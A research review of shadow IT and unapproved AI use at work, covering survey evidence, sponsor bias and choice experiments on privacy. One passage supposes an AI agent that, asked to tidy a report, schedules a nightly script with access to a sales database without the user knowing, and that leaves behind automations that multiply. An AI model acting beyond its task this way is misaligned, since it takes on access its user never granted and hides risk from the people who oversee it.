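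Criminologists use the term "neutralisation" for the justifications that let people break a rule without feeling guilty. In *Justifying Shadow IT Usage*, Haag and Eckhardt (2015) proposed a laboratory test of three of these justifications: that breaking the rule was necessary, that it hurt nobody, and that the rule was unjust. They expected these justifications to matter less where guidelines explicitly banned the systems being used.

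Another justification is the "metaphor of the ledger", in which people feel that their good work makes up for a small violation. *A new perspective on neutralization and deterrence* (2017) surveyed employees at four organisations and found that this justification predicted both the intention to use shadow IT and actual use. The finding on actual use is more valuable because so much of this research measures only intentions. It still doesn't show which came first, since employees may install a program for convenience and feel entitled to it only afterwards.

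Users and non-users also find different excuses persuasive. Haag, Eckhardt and Schwarz (2019) report in *The Acceptance of Justifications among Shadow IT Users and Nonusers* that users were influenced by the belief that others were breaking the rules too, while non-users accepted a colleague's justification if they expected the tool to bring benefits. Use may spread as people excuse a colleague's useful tool and then try one themselves, but the study compared the two groups without following anyone from one to the other.

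In the Dutch interviews, only five of the 32 people expressed what van Acken and colleagues call "performance-driven rule bending". One of them said that employees sometimes enter a grey area, or even cross it, because they can't tell a client that the work is unfinished. Such rule bending comes close to knowingly trading security for capability.

Other attitudes that favoured shadow IT rested on mistaken beliefs. Six people thought the firm's safeguards would catch anything dangerous they installed, so they were not knowingly trading security for capability. Another six thought they used no shadow IT because the firm supplied everything they needed. Five felt reassured because their team had used a tool for years without trouble, much like some of the employees Kirlappos and colleagues studied. Eleven felt that security was a matter of common sense and needed little discussion. One person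 could hold several of these attitudes, and an interview study of one firm can't show how common they are elsewhere.

Some consultants shifted the risk to their clients by working on a client's laptop or under a client's software licences, which made the client responsible for the tools. One manager openly described this as putting the risk "in their shoes". This protects the consultant's employer and may be sensible, since the client asked for the tool, but it doesn't make the tool any safer. Researchers who look only at the consulting firm will wrongly record the risk as avoided.

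### Personal phones and computers

Using a personal device for work (BYOD) counts as shadow IT only when the employer has not approved it. Employers that allow personal phones often require software that enforces a passcode or can erase company data remotely. This makes a phone the employee paid for less convenient to use, and perhaps less private. An employee who refuses the software may be protecting their own privacy, so refusal does not show that they care little about the company's security.

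The Dutch firm denied access to any phone without its management software. In the survey, 76% of employees said they did not use private devices or personal email for work, a much better record than the firm had with self-installed applications. The study cannot establish whether the controls explain the difference, because it had no comparison group and no figures from before the controls. Employees may also have had little need for a second phone.

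The controls also covered only a phone's access to company systems, not what people did on phones outside those systems. One manager said that if the firm blocks a website people need, "you grab your phone, where it is not blocked". Some of the employees who used private devices or accounts forwarded work emails to themselves. Neither habit would show up in a count of the phones that connect to the company's network.

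The harder question is whether seeing a security risk makes people less likely to use their own phone once researchers account for how useful it is to them. A simple comparison can get this badly wrong. Imagine a firm with 100 travelling staff, who gain a lot from using their own phones, and 100 office staff, who gain little. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Sees a high risk | Sees a low risk |
|---|---|---|
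| Travelling staff who use their own phone | 48 of 80 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Office staff who use their own phone | 2 of 20 (10%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All staff who use their own phone | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

Among staff who benefit equally from using their phones, those who see a high risk are 20 percentage points less likely to use them than those who see a low risk. Across the whole firm the pattern reverses, because the staff who benefit most also see the most risk. A manager who looked only at the overall figure might wrongly conclude that staff don't care about security.

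The published averages in the meta-analysis don't settle this, because Cram and colleagues calculated the link between each belief and compliance separately. *Understanding Shadow IT usage intention* examined usefulness and deterrents together and found that usefulness mattered but sanctions did not. However, a sanction is a risk to the employee, whereas a breach mostly harms the employer and its clients. An employee could disregard the threat of a warning letter and still take care with a client's data, or the other way round.

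Studies that recruit only people who already use unapproved tools cannot show how many others considered the risk and decided against it. *Investigating the influence of emotions on Shadow IT usage behaviours* surveyed 480 users of unapproved tools and found that they felt satisfied however much control they had over their use. *Impacts on Employee Coping Behaviors of Opportunities and Threats* asked 429 users how they balanced benefits and risks. Both studies can help explain how people behave once they have started using these tools.

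Overwork, which has little to do with attitudes to risk, may also lead employees to use shadow IT. *Understanding Shadow IT usage* (2025) surveyed 345 employees in Nigeria and found that access to IT and work overload were both related to strain and to the use of shadow IT. If overload causes some of this use, an employer could reduce it by hiring more people, without changing any security rules. The survey can't confirm that overload is a cause, since busy employees may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

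### Cloud services

When cloud services were new, companies regularly ranked security in surveys as the main barrier to adopting them, but then adopted them anyway. They may have accepted a known risk in return for capability. They may instead have learned that cloud providers protected data better than they could themselves, or the services may have become more secure over time.

The survey rankings can't distinguish between these explanations, because a ranking shows only which barrier the most firms name. Suppose 60% of firms named security and 50% named cost, and these figures later fell to 20% and 10%. Security would still rank first, although the share of firms naming it would have fallen by two-thirds.

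Who answers the survey also matters. Klotz and colleagues cite interviews in which all ten IT managers raised security threats, but only four of ten business managers were concerned about them. If IT managers fill in the surveys while business managers sign up for the services, a company can appear to accept a risk that the manager who chose the service hardly considered. A department can easily subscribe to a cloud service on its own because it doesn't need the IT department to install anything.

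If firms were accepting the risk, those that moved to the cloud should have rated it about as high as those that didn't, and moved because they expected to gain more. The Dutch study offers a weak parallel among individuals. Most interviewees knew about data leaks, and 28% of the employees surveyed used outside cloud services for client projects. But the study can't show that the people who knew about leaks were the ones using these services, and an employee's choice of file-sharing site differs from a firm's decision to move its systems.

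If firms were learning that providers were safer, their concern should have fallen with experience. Surveys showing such a fall would not be enough to establish this, because using a service can make people less worried whether or not it is safe. The Dutch consultants, for example, trusted a tool because it had been around for years. A better test would compare breaches at firms that moved to the cloud with breaches at similar firms that did not, though firms with good security teams may have moved sooner.

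Testing the third explanation, that cloud services became more secure, also requires data on breaches, which are harder to interpret because the provider and the customer share responsibility for security. The provider typically secures the buildings, machines and underlying software, and the customer decides who can read the data. In 2019 an intruder used a misconfigured firewall to reach data that the bank Capital One kept on Amazon's cloud, and obtained information about roughly 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. A provider can therefore be better at security than its customers and still host a very large breach. Some providers later changed their default settings to make accidental exposure harder.

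The breach shows why the second explanation is incomplete, although one case can't show how often customers make such mistakes. A firm might correctly conclude that the provider's machines are safer than its own but wrongly conclude that its data is now safe, and so accept a risk without knowing it. All three explanations could be true of different firms, or of the same firm at different times. The growth of cloud services is therefore poor evidence that companies knowingly traded security for capability, even though many named security as their biggest worry.

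### How far the comparison with AI holds

People seem to use unapproved AI tools for much the same reasons they used other unapproved software. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues list drafting documents, writing code, analysing data and preparing presentations among the common uses, all of which are ordinary work. The surveys of shadow AI in the next section provide a more direct test of this comparison. If it holds, an employer who offers a good approved tool should do better than one who only warns about bad ones. But the approved tool would have to keep pace with its rivals, and people may keep using what they are used to.

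Bans are also likely to lead some people to hide their use of AI tools, as bans on earlier technology may have done. Haag and Eckhardt argue that employees turn to shadow IT because of obstacles, so blocking it adds another obstacle and drives them to hide their use. They leave this expectation for others to test. The Dutch manager's remark about blocked websites supports it, and Klotz and colleagues report that employees can get around technical monitoring.

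Employees may have reason to hide their use of shadow IT even when it goes well. In an experiment in *Shadow IT Use, Outcome Effects, and Subjective Performance Evaluation* (Wood, 2017), participants deciding whether to give an employee a bonus were less likely to reward someone who had used shadow IT, whether the results were good or bad. An employee who expects this has an incentive to share the finished work but not how they did it, and the employer then doesn't learn which tools are worth approving.

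This evidence doesn't show that bans fail. Suppose 400 employees use an outside service, and a ban reduces the number in the company's logs to 100. If 200 of the other 300 have switched to their own phones, which the logs don't cover, the ban has stopped only 100 people. It has stopped 280 if only 20 have switched. The logs are identical in both cases, so judging a ban requires measuring hidden use.

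Employers have other options once they find an unapproved system. *Leaving the Shadow* profiled 27 such systems using 35 interviews and identified four outcomes: the organisation phased the system out, replaced it, let the IT department take it over, or let the business unit keep managing it openly. The last two are possible only if someone finds the system, which is harder when employees fear punishment.

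Finding AI agents may be harder than finding earlier software. An employer can often see when staff visit a chatbot's website from the office network, but a model that runs on a laptop produces no outside traffic. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers and tested it on a set of programs that included 12 synthetic agents. It found every agent in most of the test runs, but in a separate test only about one scan in three caught an agent that ran intermittently. They used a single workstation, so the results show where detection can fail but don't measure how often it does in real companies.

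Earlier shadow IT is a weaker comparison for AI tools that can act. A file-sharing site mostly exposes what the employee uploads, but an agent can install packages, schedule scripts and call outside services with all of its user's privileges. Canale and Soulis argue that the scripts and automations an agent leaves behind are further shadow IT, and that some may create more. In their model, shadow IT grows exponentially once they multiply faster than the organisation retires them.

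For example, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm has 100 of these creations and that every 100 lead to 10 more each month. If the firm finds and retires 5 in every 100 a month, it will have about 180 after a year. If it retires 12 in every 100, it will have about 78. A moderate improvement in finding them turns growth into decline. Canale and Soulis present their model as an argument, not a measurement, and agents may create other automated tools too slowly for any of this to matter.

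Agents make it harder to tell which risks a user has accepted. Employees know when they have installed an unapproved spreadsheet program, but someone who lets an agent tidy up a weekly report may not know that the agent has scheduled a nightly script with access to the sales database.

AI products also change much faster than researchers can study them. Van Acken and colleagues finished their survey in May 2023 and published it in August 2024. In a similar period, a coding agent can gain new abilities, lose old restrictions and change its default settings, as Claude Code did in August 2026. This makes experience a worse guide than it was for older software. A team that has used a file-sharing site for five years knows something about it, but a year without accidents is weaker evidence that an agent is safe if its maker has since given it more freedom. Fast change can also help, because an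 employee who chose a risky tool last year may now have a safer one that is just as capable.

The risks of AI tools are probably less well measured too, although the older research did not measure risk very well either. A third of the works that Klotz and colleagues reviewed discussed security or privacy risks, but that figure doesn't show how often unapproved software led to a breach. Without breach rates, nobody can tell whether the workers who ignored the danger were reckless or right. The gap matters even more for AI agents. If the study of German and Italian executives is correct that people use shadow IT less when a breach is more likely, a believable estimate of the odds could change behaviour, but employers have little past experience on which to base one for an agent.

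## Surveys of workers who use unapproved AI tools

In the largest survey on this subject, 44% of employees who use AI at work admitted using it in ways that break their employer's policies or guidelines. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 32,000 workers for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). The full sample was over 48,000 people in 47 countries, surveyed from November 2024 to January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025).

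The questionnaire asked how often people had done each of several things at work. KPMG (2025), which collaborated on the study, reports that 13% of employees who use AI at work had "rarely" broken policies or guidelines with it and 31% had done so at least sometimes. Among all employees, including the 27% who never use AI at work, about 32% had ever broken a rule this way and about 23% had done so more than rarely.

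The question doesn't mention security, and it covers more than the use of unapproved tools, because pasting customer records into an approved chatbot may also break a guideline. Many respondents may also have broken rules they didn't know about, since 56% of AI users said they had used AI at work without knowing whether their employer allowed it.

Such behaviour was most common where the employer had banned generative AI (67%) and least common where it had no policy (33%). These percentages cover only people who use AI, and under a ban nearly all of them are breaking a rule, so KPMG's suggestion that bans may be ineffective doesn't follow from the higher rate. In an invented example, 12 of 100 employees at a firm with a ban still use AI and 8 admit a violation, while at a firm of the same size without a ban, 75 use AI and 25 admit a violation. The rate among users is twice as high under the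 ban, but there are a third as many violators. Some people do seem to obey bans, since 14% of the employees who never used AI at work said one reason was that their employer did not approve or allow it.

### Why estimates run from 27% to 81%

Most other surveys have a sponsor with something to sell. 1Password's *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025) comes from a company that manages access to work accounts, and BlackFog (2026) sells software that stops data leaving a firm. The web page for UpGuard's *The State of Shadow AI* advertises a product that detects shadow AI. Microsoft, which published *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, sells an approved alternative to such tools, as does TrustedTech, the Microsoft reseller behind *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security*. PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools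 or Services at Work* (2026) comes from a company whose software helps firms handle IT failures. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* covers a survey by the computer maker Lenovo, and MarketingProfs covers one by the news site Cybernews.

| Survey | Sample | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | 5,200 desk workers in six countries, 2025 | Employees who have used AI applications their company did not buy or approve | 27% |
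| Lenovo, in HRD | 6,000 employees in 12 countries, December 2025 to January 2026 | Employees who use AI outside the IT department's oversight | 20–33% |
| TrustedTech | 2,001 employees in the UK and US, March 2026 | Employees who use unapproved AI tools | 48% |
| BlackFog | 2,000 employees in the UK and US, November 2025 | Employees who use AI tools their employer has not sanctioned | 49% |
| Cybernews, in MarketingProfs | 1,003 employed US adults, August 2025 | Employees who use AI tools their employer has not approved | 59% |
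| PagerDuty | 1,250 office workers in four countries, April 2026 | AI users who have used tools they believed company policy did not allow | 66% |
| Microsoft | 2,003 UK employees, October 2025 | Employees who have ever used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71% |
| UpGuard | 1,020 employees in the UK and US, July to August 2025 | Employees who use unapproved AI tools | 81% |

Survey estimates vary partly because some count anyone who has ever tried an unapproved AI tool. In UpGuard's survey, more than 80% of employees had used one, but SC Media reports that only 50% did so regularly. In Microsoft's survey, the share falls from 71% to 51% if it includes only people who use the tools every week.

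"Unapproved" is also a loose term. It can mean that the employer has banned a tool, or only that nobody has considered it. In the Cybernews survey, 57% said their direct manager knew about their use of unapproved tools and supported it. Canale and Soulis cite an older figure from a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn, which found that 78% of AI users bring their own AI tools to work. That figure is about who supplied the tool, and an employer may be happy for staff to bring their own.

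The results also depend on who was sampled. UpGuard recruited the employees it surveyed through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, according to ChannelBuzz.ca's *68% of security leaders admit to unauthorized AI usage* (2025). These people probably use AI more than the average worker. TrustedTech's 48% is halfway between its results for decision-makers (65%) and for staff below that level (31%), which fits its statement that it split the sample evenly by seniority. Few workforces are half decision-makers. If decision-makers were 20% of employees, the same rates would give a total of about 38%.

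Much of the unapproved AI use in the PagerDuty survey was not secret, although people sometimes describe the result as two thirds of workers admitting to secret use. Of those who had used tools they thought were against policy, 53% had received informal feedback about it, and 48% had faced formal consequences such as a warning. The second figure would mean that nearly a third of all AI users in the survey had faced formal consequences, which is hard to believe, particularly as 87% of respondents said their leaders trusted staff to work out which AI tools suited them. Some respondents may have misread the question or answered carelessly.

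Leading questions mostly inflate estimates of what people are willing to do. CalypsoAI (2025), an AI security company, found that 52% of US employees would use AI to make their job easier, even if that broke company policy. This wording includes a benefit but no penalty. When TrustedTech asked whether people would keep using AI despite a ban and possible disciplinary action, 37% of decision-makers and 19% of other staff said yes. The accountancy firm EisnerAmper asked 1,017 US desk workers about a ban, and Accounting Today's *People say they'd use AI even if it was banned* reports that 28.3% would continue and 14.5% might. The samples differ, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

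A commercial motive does not by itself produce a high estimate, since 1Password and Lenovo also have products to sell. The motive shows more clearly in how sponsors present their results. CalypsoAI announced that 42% of security professionals "knowingly" use AI against policy, while SecurityInfoWatch's *Even Security Leaders Are Breaking AI Rules* describes the same 42% as people who *would* do so if it made their work easier. UpGuard's head of research claims that security training increases shadow AI use, but the survey found only that people who said they understood AI security requirements also used unapproved tools more regularly. Keen AI users may be more likely to take the training.

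Sponsored figures also get reused. CIO Influence lists findings from a report by Teramind, another vendor, including that 45% of employees find ways around restrictions and that 60% think the benefits of unsanctioned AI outweigh the security risks when there is a deadline. UpGuard and BlackFog published the same two percentages for nearly identical statements, so counting Teramind as a third source may mean counting the same respondents twice.

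Research that isn't tied to selling a product also suggests that shadow AI is common, though it doesn't provide a reliable percentage. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026, and all but one organisation reported shadow AI. One leader guessed that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used it. The remaining organisation credited its early and comprehensive blocking of unapproved tools, which is limited evidence that blocking can work.

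### Who knew the risk and used the tool anyway

All the results in the table measure use, which does not by itself show a knowing trade of security for capability.

One question in BlackFog's survey comes closest to measuring the trade between security and capability. In that survey, 60% of respondents agreed that the security risks of unsanctioned AI are worth taking to speed up their work or meet a deadline. The statement mentions both the risk and the gain but doesn't specify the size of either. It also measures opinion rather than behavior. Only 49% of the same respondents used unsanctioned tools, so at least 11% agreed with the statement but didn't use them.

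In a survey by the training company Anagram, 40% of workers said they would knowingly violate company policy to finish a task more quickly, according to HR Dive. Anagram's founder called this a willingness to "trade compliance for convenience". But someone who thinks a rule is pointless may break it without believing there is any danger.

In a TrustedTech survey, 76% of UK respondents acknowledged that unapproved AI tools pose security or privacy risks and 47% used them, SecurityBrief UK reports. The survey asked about awareness and use separately, but if both figures cover the same people, between 23% and 47% of respondents knew of the risks and used the tools anyway. The minimum is 23% because the two figures add up to 123%.

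*It & telecoms workers most likely to use shadow AI* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports figures that allow the same calculation by industry. In IT and telecoms, 84% recognised the risks and 73% used unapproved tools, so at least 57% did both. In education, the figures were 76% and 38%, so at least 14% did both. These minimums are better evidence that many people use unapproved AI despite knowing it is risky than any of the headline figures are.

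Awareness differs much less between these two industries than use does. The gain from AI seems to differ more. In IT and telecoms, 52% of workers said AI saved them at least five hours a week, compared with 19% in education. This fits the economic models if people mostly respond to what they stand to gain. But people who use AI more will also tend to save more time with it, so the survey can't show whether larger gains lead to more use or more use leads to larger gains.

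In Microsoft's survey, only 32% were concerned about the privacy of company or customer data that people enter into consumer AI tools, and 29% about the security of their organisation's IT systems. Employees can recognise that a leak is possible without worrying about it, because their employer and its clients would bear most of the loss. Many users may not consider the trade-off at all. KPMG reports that most employees seldom reflect on whether they are using AI appropriately or weigh its benefits against its risks.

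When TrustedTech asked decision-makers why they used shadow AI, 28% said unapproved tools were more efficient, which people must believe if they are knowingly trading security for capability. But 24% feared that their organisation would see how often they used AI and that this could harm their careers, and 23% did not want their manager to monitor them. These people are protecting their own privacy at the possible expense of their employer's security, and a more capable approved tool would not persuade them to switch if it kept the same logs.

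Surveys also disagree about how many people don't know the rules. 1Password asked employees why they had downloaded apps of any kind without checking with IT. Only 4% said they hadn't known they needed to, while more than two in five cited convenience and a similar share cited productivity. But Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* reports that about 14% of employees in the TrustedTech survey did not know whether their AI tools had approval. It may be less obvious that a rule applies to a website than to a program that has to be installed.

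A survey could test much more directly whether workers knowingly trade security for capability. It would ask each user of an unapproved tool whether they knew of a security risk, whether they had an approved tool that could do the job, and, if so, why they had not used it. It would then report how many people's answers to all three questions fit such a trade, instead of a separate percentage for each question.

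### When no approved tool exists

In Microsoft's survey, 28% said they turned to shadow AI because their company did not provide an approved option, while 41% said they chose tools they already used in their personal lives, much like the Dutch consultants who stored work files on Dropbox. Among decision-makers in TrustedTech's survey, 29% cited limited access to approved tools, though this could mean that a tool existed but they had no licence for it. In the Lenovo survey, 22% of AI users said their employer provided no AI tools for work.

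The lack of an approved tool seems to explain a substantial minority of shadow AI use. In BlackFog's survey, 63% of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if their company offered no approved option. Workers who lacked an approved tool could still have done the task without AI, so they may have knowingly traded security for capability. But their choice doesn't show that they would turn down a safe AI tool.

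Supplying an approved tool does not end the use of unapproved ones. The Australian leaders said that shadow AI existed before the approved tools arrived and persisted afterward. Approved tools may also do too little, and 44% of PagerDuty's respondents had used AI to get around the limitations of their company's approved tools.

### A group with unusually much to gain

Blind and low-vision software professionals can gain a great deal from AI, and some use it secretly when their employers ban it. Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 such professionals for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, most in mid-2024 and the rest in early 2025. Eight worked for companies that banned generative AI, and five of those eight admitted using it secretly. Three people described using a personal laptop to avoid leaving traces on company machines.

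One participant said that finding an error in 1,000 lines of code with a screen reader, which reads text aloud, could take a whole day, whereas ChatGPT could point directly to missing brackets on line 998. Others used AI to describe diagrams and screenshots so they didn't have to keep asking sighted colleagues for help. Using AI could also keep clients from learning of their disability, which one participant had lost projects many times after disclosing.

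Some of these workers could not use the approved tool. One company had built its own chatbot for staff, but the interface did not work for a blind employee. In a survey, this employer would still count as providing an approved tool.

The participants knew they were taking a risk, but they mostly talked about personal risks. They worried about losing their jobs if their employer caught them, and about looking incompetent if they missed an AI error that a sighted colleague would have spotted. One described having to choose between using AI behind the scenes and being slower than everyone else. The study is therefore good evidence that people will break a ban for a large enough gain, but weaker evidence about how they treat the risk of a data breach. Some held back despite the benefits. One, whose employer later approved certain models, said it had been a challenge to resist using them beforehand.

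### Why senior staff report more risk-taking

Senior staff generally say they are more willing to take risks with AI. In BlackFog's survey, 69% of presidents and top executives and 66% of directors and senior vice-presidents believed that speed matters more than privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff and 38% of junior executives. TrustedTech found a similar gap in the use of unapproved tools, with 73% of top executives using them. Cybernews found that 93% of executives and senior managers used them, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

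Use of unapproved AI tools does not rise steadily with seniority in either survey. TrustedTech describes shadow AI as rising "almost perfectly" with seniority, but it reports higher use among entry-level staff (36%) than among everyone below decision-maker level (31%), so some group between those levels must use it less than entry-level staff do. In UpGuard's survey, as CIO Dive reports, overall use was highest among mid-level managers and junior employees, and executives led only in regular use. Online panels also rely on respondents to report their own rank, which some may exaggerate to qualify for more surveys.

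The gap probably exists partly because senior staff are more likely to use AI. If senior and junior AI users broke the rules equally often, senior staff would have to be about twice as likely to use AI to produce TrustedTech's gap of 65% to 31%. PagerDuty found a smaller difference in personal use, with 90% of senior leaders using AI at least occasionally, compared with 64% of mid-level managers and below, a ratio of 1.4. If use at work is similar, this difference explains a good part of the gap but not all of it.

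Authority plausibly explains much of the rest. In the PagerDuty survey, 81% thought that their company had different AI rules for leaders or applied the rules to them differently, and 78% of senior leaders agreed. UpGuard's head of research suggests that executives feel entitled to exempt themselves. Among TrustedTech's decision-makers, 42% believed their employer monitored their use of AI tools, compared with 23% of junior staff, so they don't seem to be counting on going unnoticed. They may expect to be forgiven. Executives who can approve tools may not see their own use as unauthorised.

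There is less evidence for workload as an explanation. The global study found a moderate correlation (0.31) between strain at work and careless use of AI, but this covers employees of every rank and does not show that senior staff are under more strain. Executives may also gain more personally from finishing work faster, which would make the same risk more attractive to them even if they were no busier.

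If exposure is the main cause, the gap should narrow as junior staff come to use AI as much as their managers do. If authority is the main cause, the gap should persist, and stricter rules would mostly restrain junior employees and have little effect on the people who usually have access to the most sensitive information.

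## Choice experiments that put a price on privacy and security

BlackFog asked workers whether the security risks of unapproved AI are worth taking to meet a deadline, but did not say how big the risk was or how much time the tool would save. A discrete-choice experiment can specify both, because the researchers invent the products people choose between. They vary the products' features at random and estimate from people's choices how much each feature matters.

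*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a choice experiment with 1,999 US adults who use AI assistants. Each person made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans and could reject both. The plans differed in monthly price and in whether humans review conversations, whether the provider trains its model on them, and whether answers contain sponsored content.

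### Turning choices into dollars

Zou assumes that each plan has a value, V, which adds up the effects of its features and its price:

V = (b₁ × human review) + (b₂ × training) + (b₃ × sponsored answers) + (b₄ × price)

Each of the first three features counts as 1 if the plan has it and 0 if not. The experiment estimates the coefficients, b₁ to b₄. People don't always pick the plan with the higher V, because they have reasons that the model leaves out or because they answer carelessly. The model, called a conditional logit, therefore predicts only a probability. For plans A and B it is

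P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

Two plans of equal value each have a 50% chance of being chosen. Dividing an unwanted feature's coefficient by the price coefficient gives the willingness to pay to avoid that feature.

| Protection | Willingness to pay per month | Effect on the plan's chances | Choices in which people named it as the main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | +11.6 points | 29% |
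| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | +6.7 points | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | +3.1 points | 16% |

Price was the main reason in another 38% of choices, and each extra dollar lowered a plan's chance of being chosen by about one percentage point. When two plans are nearly tied, a small change in V changes that probability by about a quarter as much, so the price coefficient must be close to −0.04. Avoiding human review therefore adds about 11.20 × 0.04 = 0.448 to V.

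Suppose a plan without human review costs $10 more than an otherwise identical plan with it. The higher price cuts its advantage by 0.40, to 0.048, and the model predicts that people choose the plan without review about 51% of the time. The prediction is 61% at equal prices and 41% at $20 more. So $11.20 is the price difference at which the model predicts an even split, not the most that anyone would pay.

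The same coefficient also implies that people would choose a plan that costs $10 more and offers nothing extra about 40% of the time. Few people would do that with their own money. If real buyers cared twice as much about price and just as much about everything else, all three dollar values would halve, to about $5.60, $3.20 and $1.50, but the ratios between them would stay the same. The finding that people care nearly four times as much about human readers as about training is therefore more reliable than either dollar figure. Zou also treats the amounts as relative valuations, not market prices.

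Participants valued privacy more when tasks were more sensitive. Avoiding human review was worth $9.45 a month for tasks that were not sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, and the value of avoiding training rose from $2.42 to $4.35. The value of avoiding sponsored answers barely changed. This pattern is some evidence that participants weighed the features instead of just clicking through.

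Two design choices make the $11.20 harder to interpret. Zou left out cases in which someone rejected both plans, so the estimate would miss people who objected to human review so strongly that they refused any plan with it. "Human review" also covers very different readers, including employers, contractors and government requesters. Someone who doesn't mind a contractor checking the quality of answers might pay a lot to prevent review by an employer.

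Zou works for Profound, which sells software that brands use to track how AI assistants present them. The company promotes the findings on its website, on a page titled *Platform Choice Privacy and Task Allocation in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Profound benefits from attention to research on which assistants people use, but its stake in how much people value privacy is less obvious.

All three features concern what a provider chooses to do with conversations it already holds, so the results put a price on privacy, not security.

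### Concern without action

More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how their conversation data is used. Yet about 60% did not know whether their assistant trains on their conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

The concern may still be serious, because users often have no option to buy more privacy. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), an audit of AI products, found that only 6 of 30 let users opt out of human review, the practice that Zou's respondents would pay most to avoid. Only 7 of 29 let users opt out of having their data used for analytics or product improvement. Someone willing to pay $11.20 a month may not find a seller, or may not believe the seller's promise, as in Akerlof's market for lemons.

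Zou's own explanation is that protective behaviour "is an information problem, not a preference problem". The survey counted how many of five protective tools each person had used, such as temporary chats, deleting history and a paid plan chosen for privacy. People who knew whether their assistant trains on conversations had used 0.34 more tools than those who did not, after Zou accounted for age, income, concern and other factors. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more tools.

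That comparison favours knowledge, because a person either knows the policy or doesn't, while concern has five levels. The least and most concerned users differ by 0.67 tools, about twice the effect of knowledge. The direction of cause is also unclear. Someone who opens the settings to delete old chats may find the training option there, and so learn the policy as a result of protecting themselves.

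An older experiment suggests that information may not be enough. Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, studied thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who were choosing digital wallets, which are apps for holding digital currency. The first version of the paper dates from 2017, before today's AI assistants. Students who said they cared about privacy gave up private data for small incentives or a little convenience. The randomised order in which the wallets appeared affected which one students adopted. More information about the privacy trade-offs did not make students less likely to act against their stated preferences.

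The small incentives sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. Because the friends were the ones who lost privacy, this result doesn't show that the students placed little value on their own. The effect of the order in which wallets were listed is harder to dismiss, since no student would say that a wallet's position on a list should decide how much privacy they have.

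Information may work better if it appears when users are about to share personal details and comes with an easy remedy. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students do realistic tasks with a copy of ChatGPT's interface. In the first session, the students concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy. In the second, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send a message containing details such as names or addresses, and offered to remove or disguise them. The students then took more steps to protect the data. Ten students are too few to measure an effect, and because all of them had the panel in their second session, practice may also have contributed to the change.

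*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users. Although 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. On average, respondents were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their search history, email or device in return for either better features or a premium subscription worth $200 a month.

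This comes close to asking people to trade security for capability, since an agent with access to someone's email can do more for them but also more damage. But a $200 subscription is worth less than that to someone who would never buy it. An average can also obscure a minority who would accept immediately, and those people are probably the most likely to use agents.

### A known risk and an uncertain one

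Zou's participants chose between plans that either had a given practice or did not. Security risks are usually a matter of probability, and people often don't know the probability. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether that uncertainty affects how people respond to a possible data leak. Participants earned small amounts of real money, in coins worth two cents each.

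The 610 participants chose between two baskets of products in an imaginary online shop. The standard basket paid 20 coins. The basket personalised by an AI system paid 35, but participants who chose it had to hand over personal data that might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm. If the data leaked, the seller would charge them 30 coins more in the next stage.

Some participants learned that the chance of a leak was 30%. Their expected loss was 9 coins, so the personalised basket was worth 26 coins on average, compared with 20 for the standard one. Others learned only that the chance was between 10% and 50%. Even at 50%, the personalised basket was also worth 20 coins on average, so participants in either group who cared only about average earnings had no reason to turn it down.

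A comparison group faced the same odds of the same surcharge, but the surcharge came from a lottery instead of a leak. Any difference between the groups should reflect feelings about the leak itself, not the money.

| What could cause the surcharge | Chose AI, 30% chance | Chose AI, 10–50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery | About 50% | 56% |
| A leak of data on preferences, such as attitude to risk | About 50% | 42% |
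| A leak of age, gender and income range | About 50% | 34% |

The threat of a leak reduced people's use of the AI below the level in the lottery group only when the odds were uncertain. A 30% risk may still have deterred people who knew the odds. About half of the people in each group that knew the odds turned down the AI, and the experiment had no risk-free group to show how many would have used it otherwise.

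Erlei and colleagues suggest that people who are given a range for the chance of a leak may assume the worst. Someone who assumes a 50% chance expects no financial gain from using the AI, so even a slight dislike of leaks would make them refuse. When the chance is known to be 30%, they would refuse only if their dislike of leaks outweighed an expected gain of 6 coins, or 12 cents.

The contrast between known and uncertain odds is less certain than it looks in the table. Each group had only about 100 people, so a real 10-point difference among those who knew the odds could easily have gone undetected. With uncertain odds, the 14-point drop for preference data was barely statistically significant, though the 22-point drop for demographic data was much clearer.

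If the result holds for security, a vague warning may deter more people from using an AI agent than an exact risk figure would, even if that figure is fairly high. Most users of agents are now like the group with uncertain odds, except that they don't even have a range.

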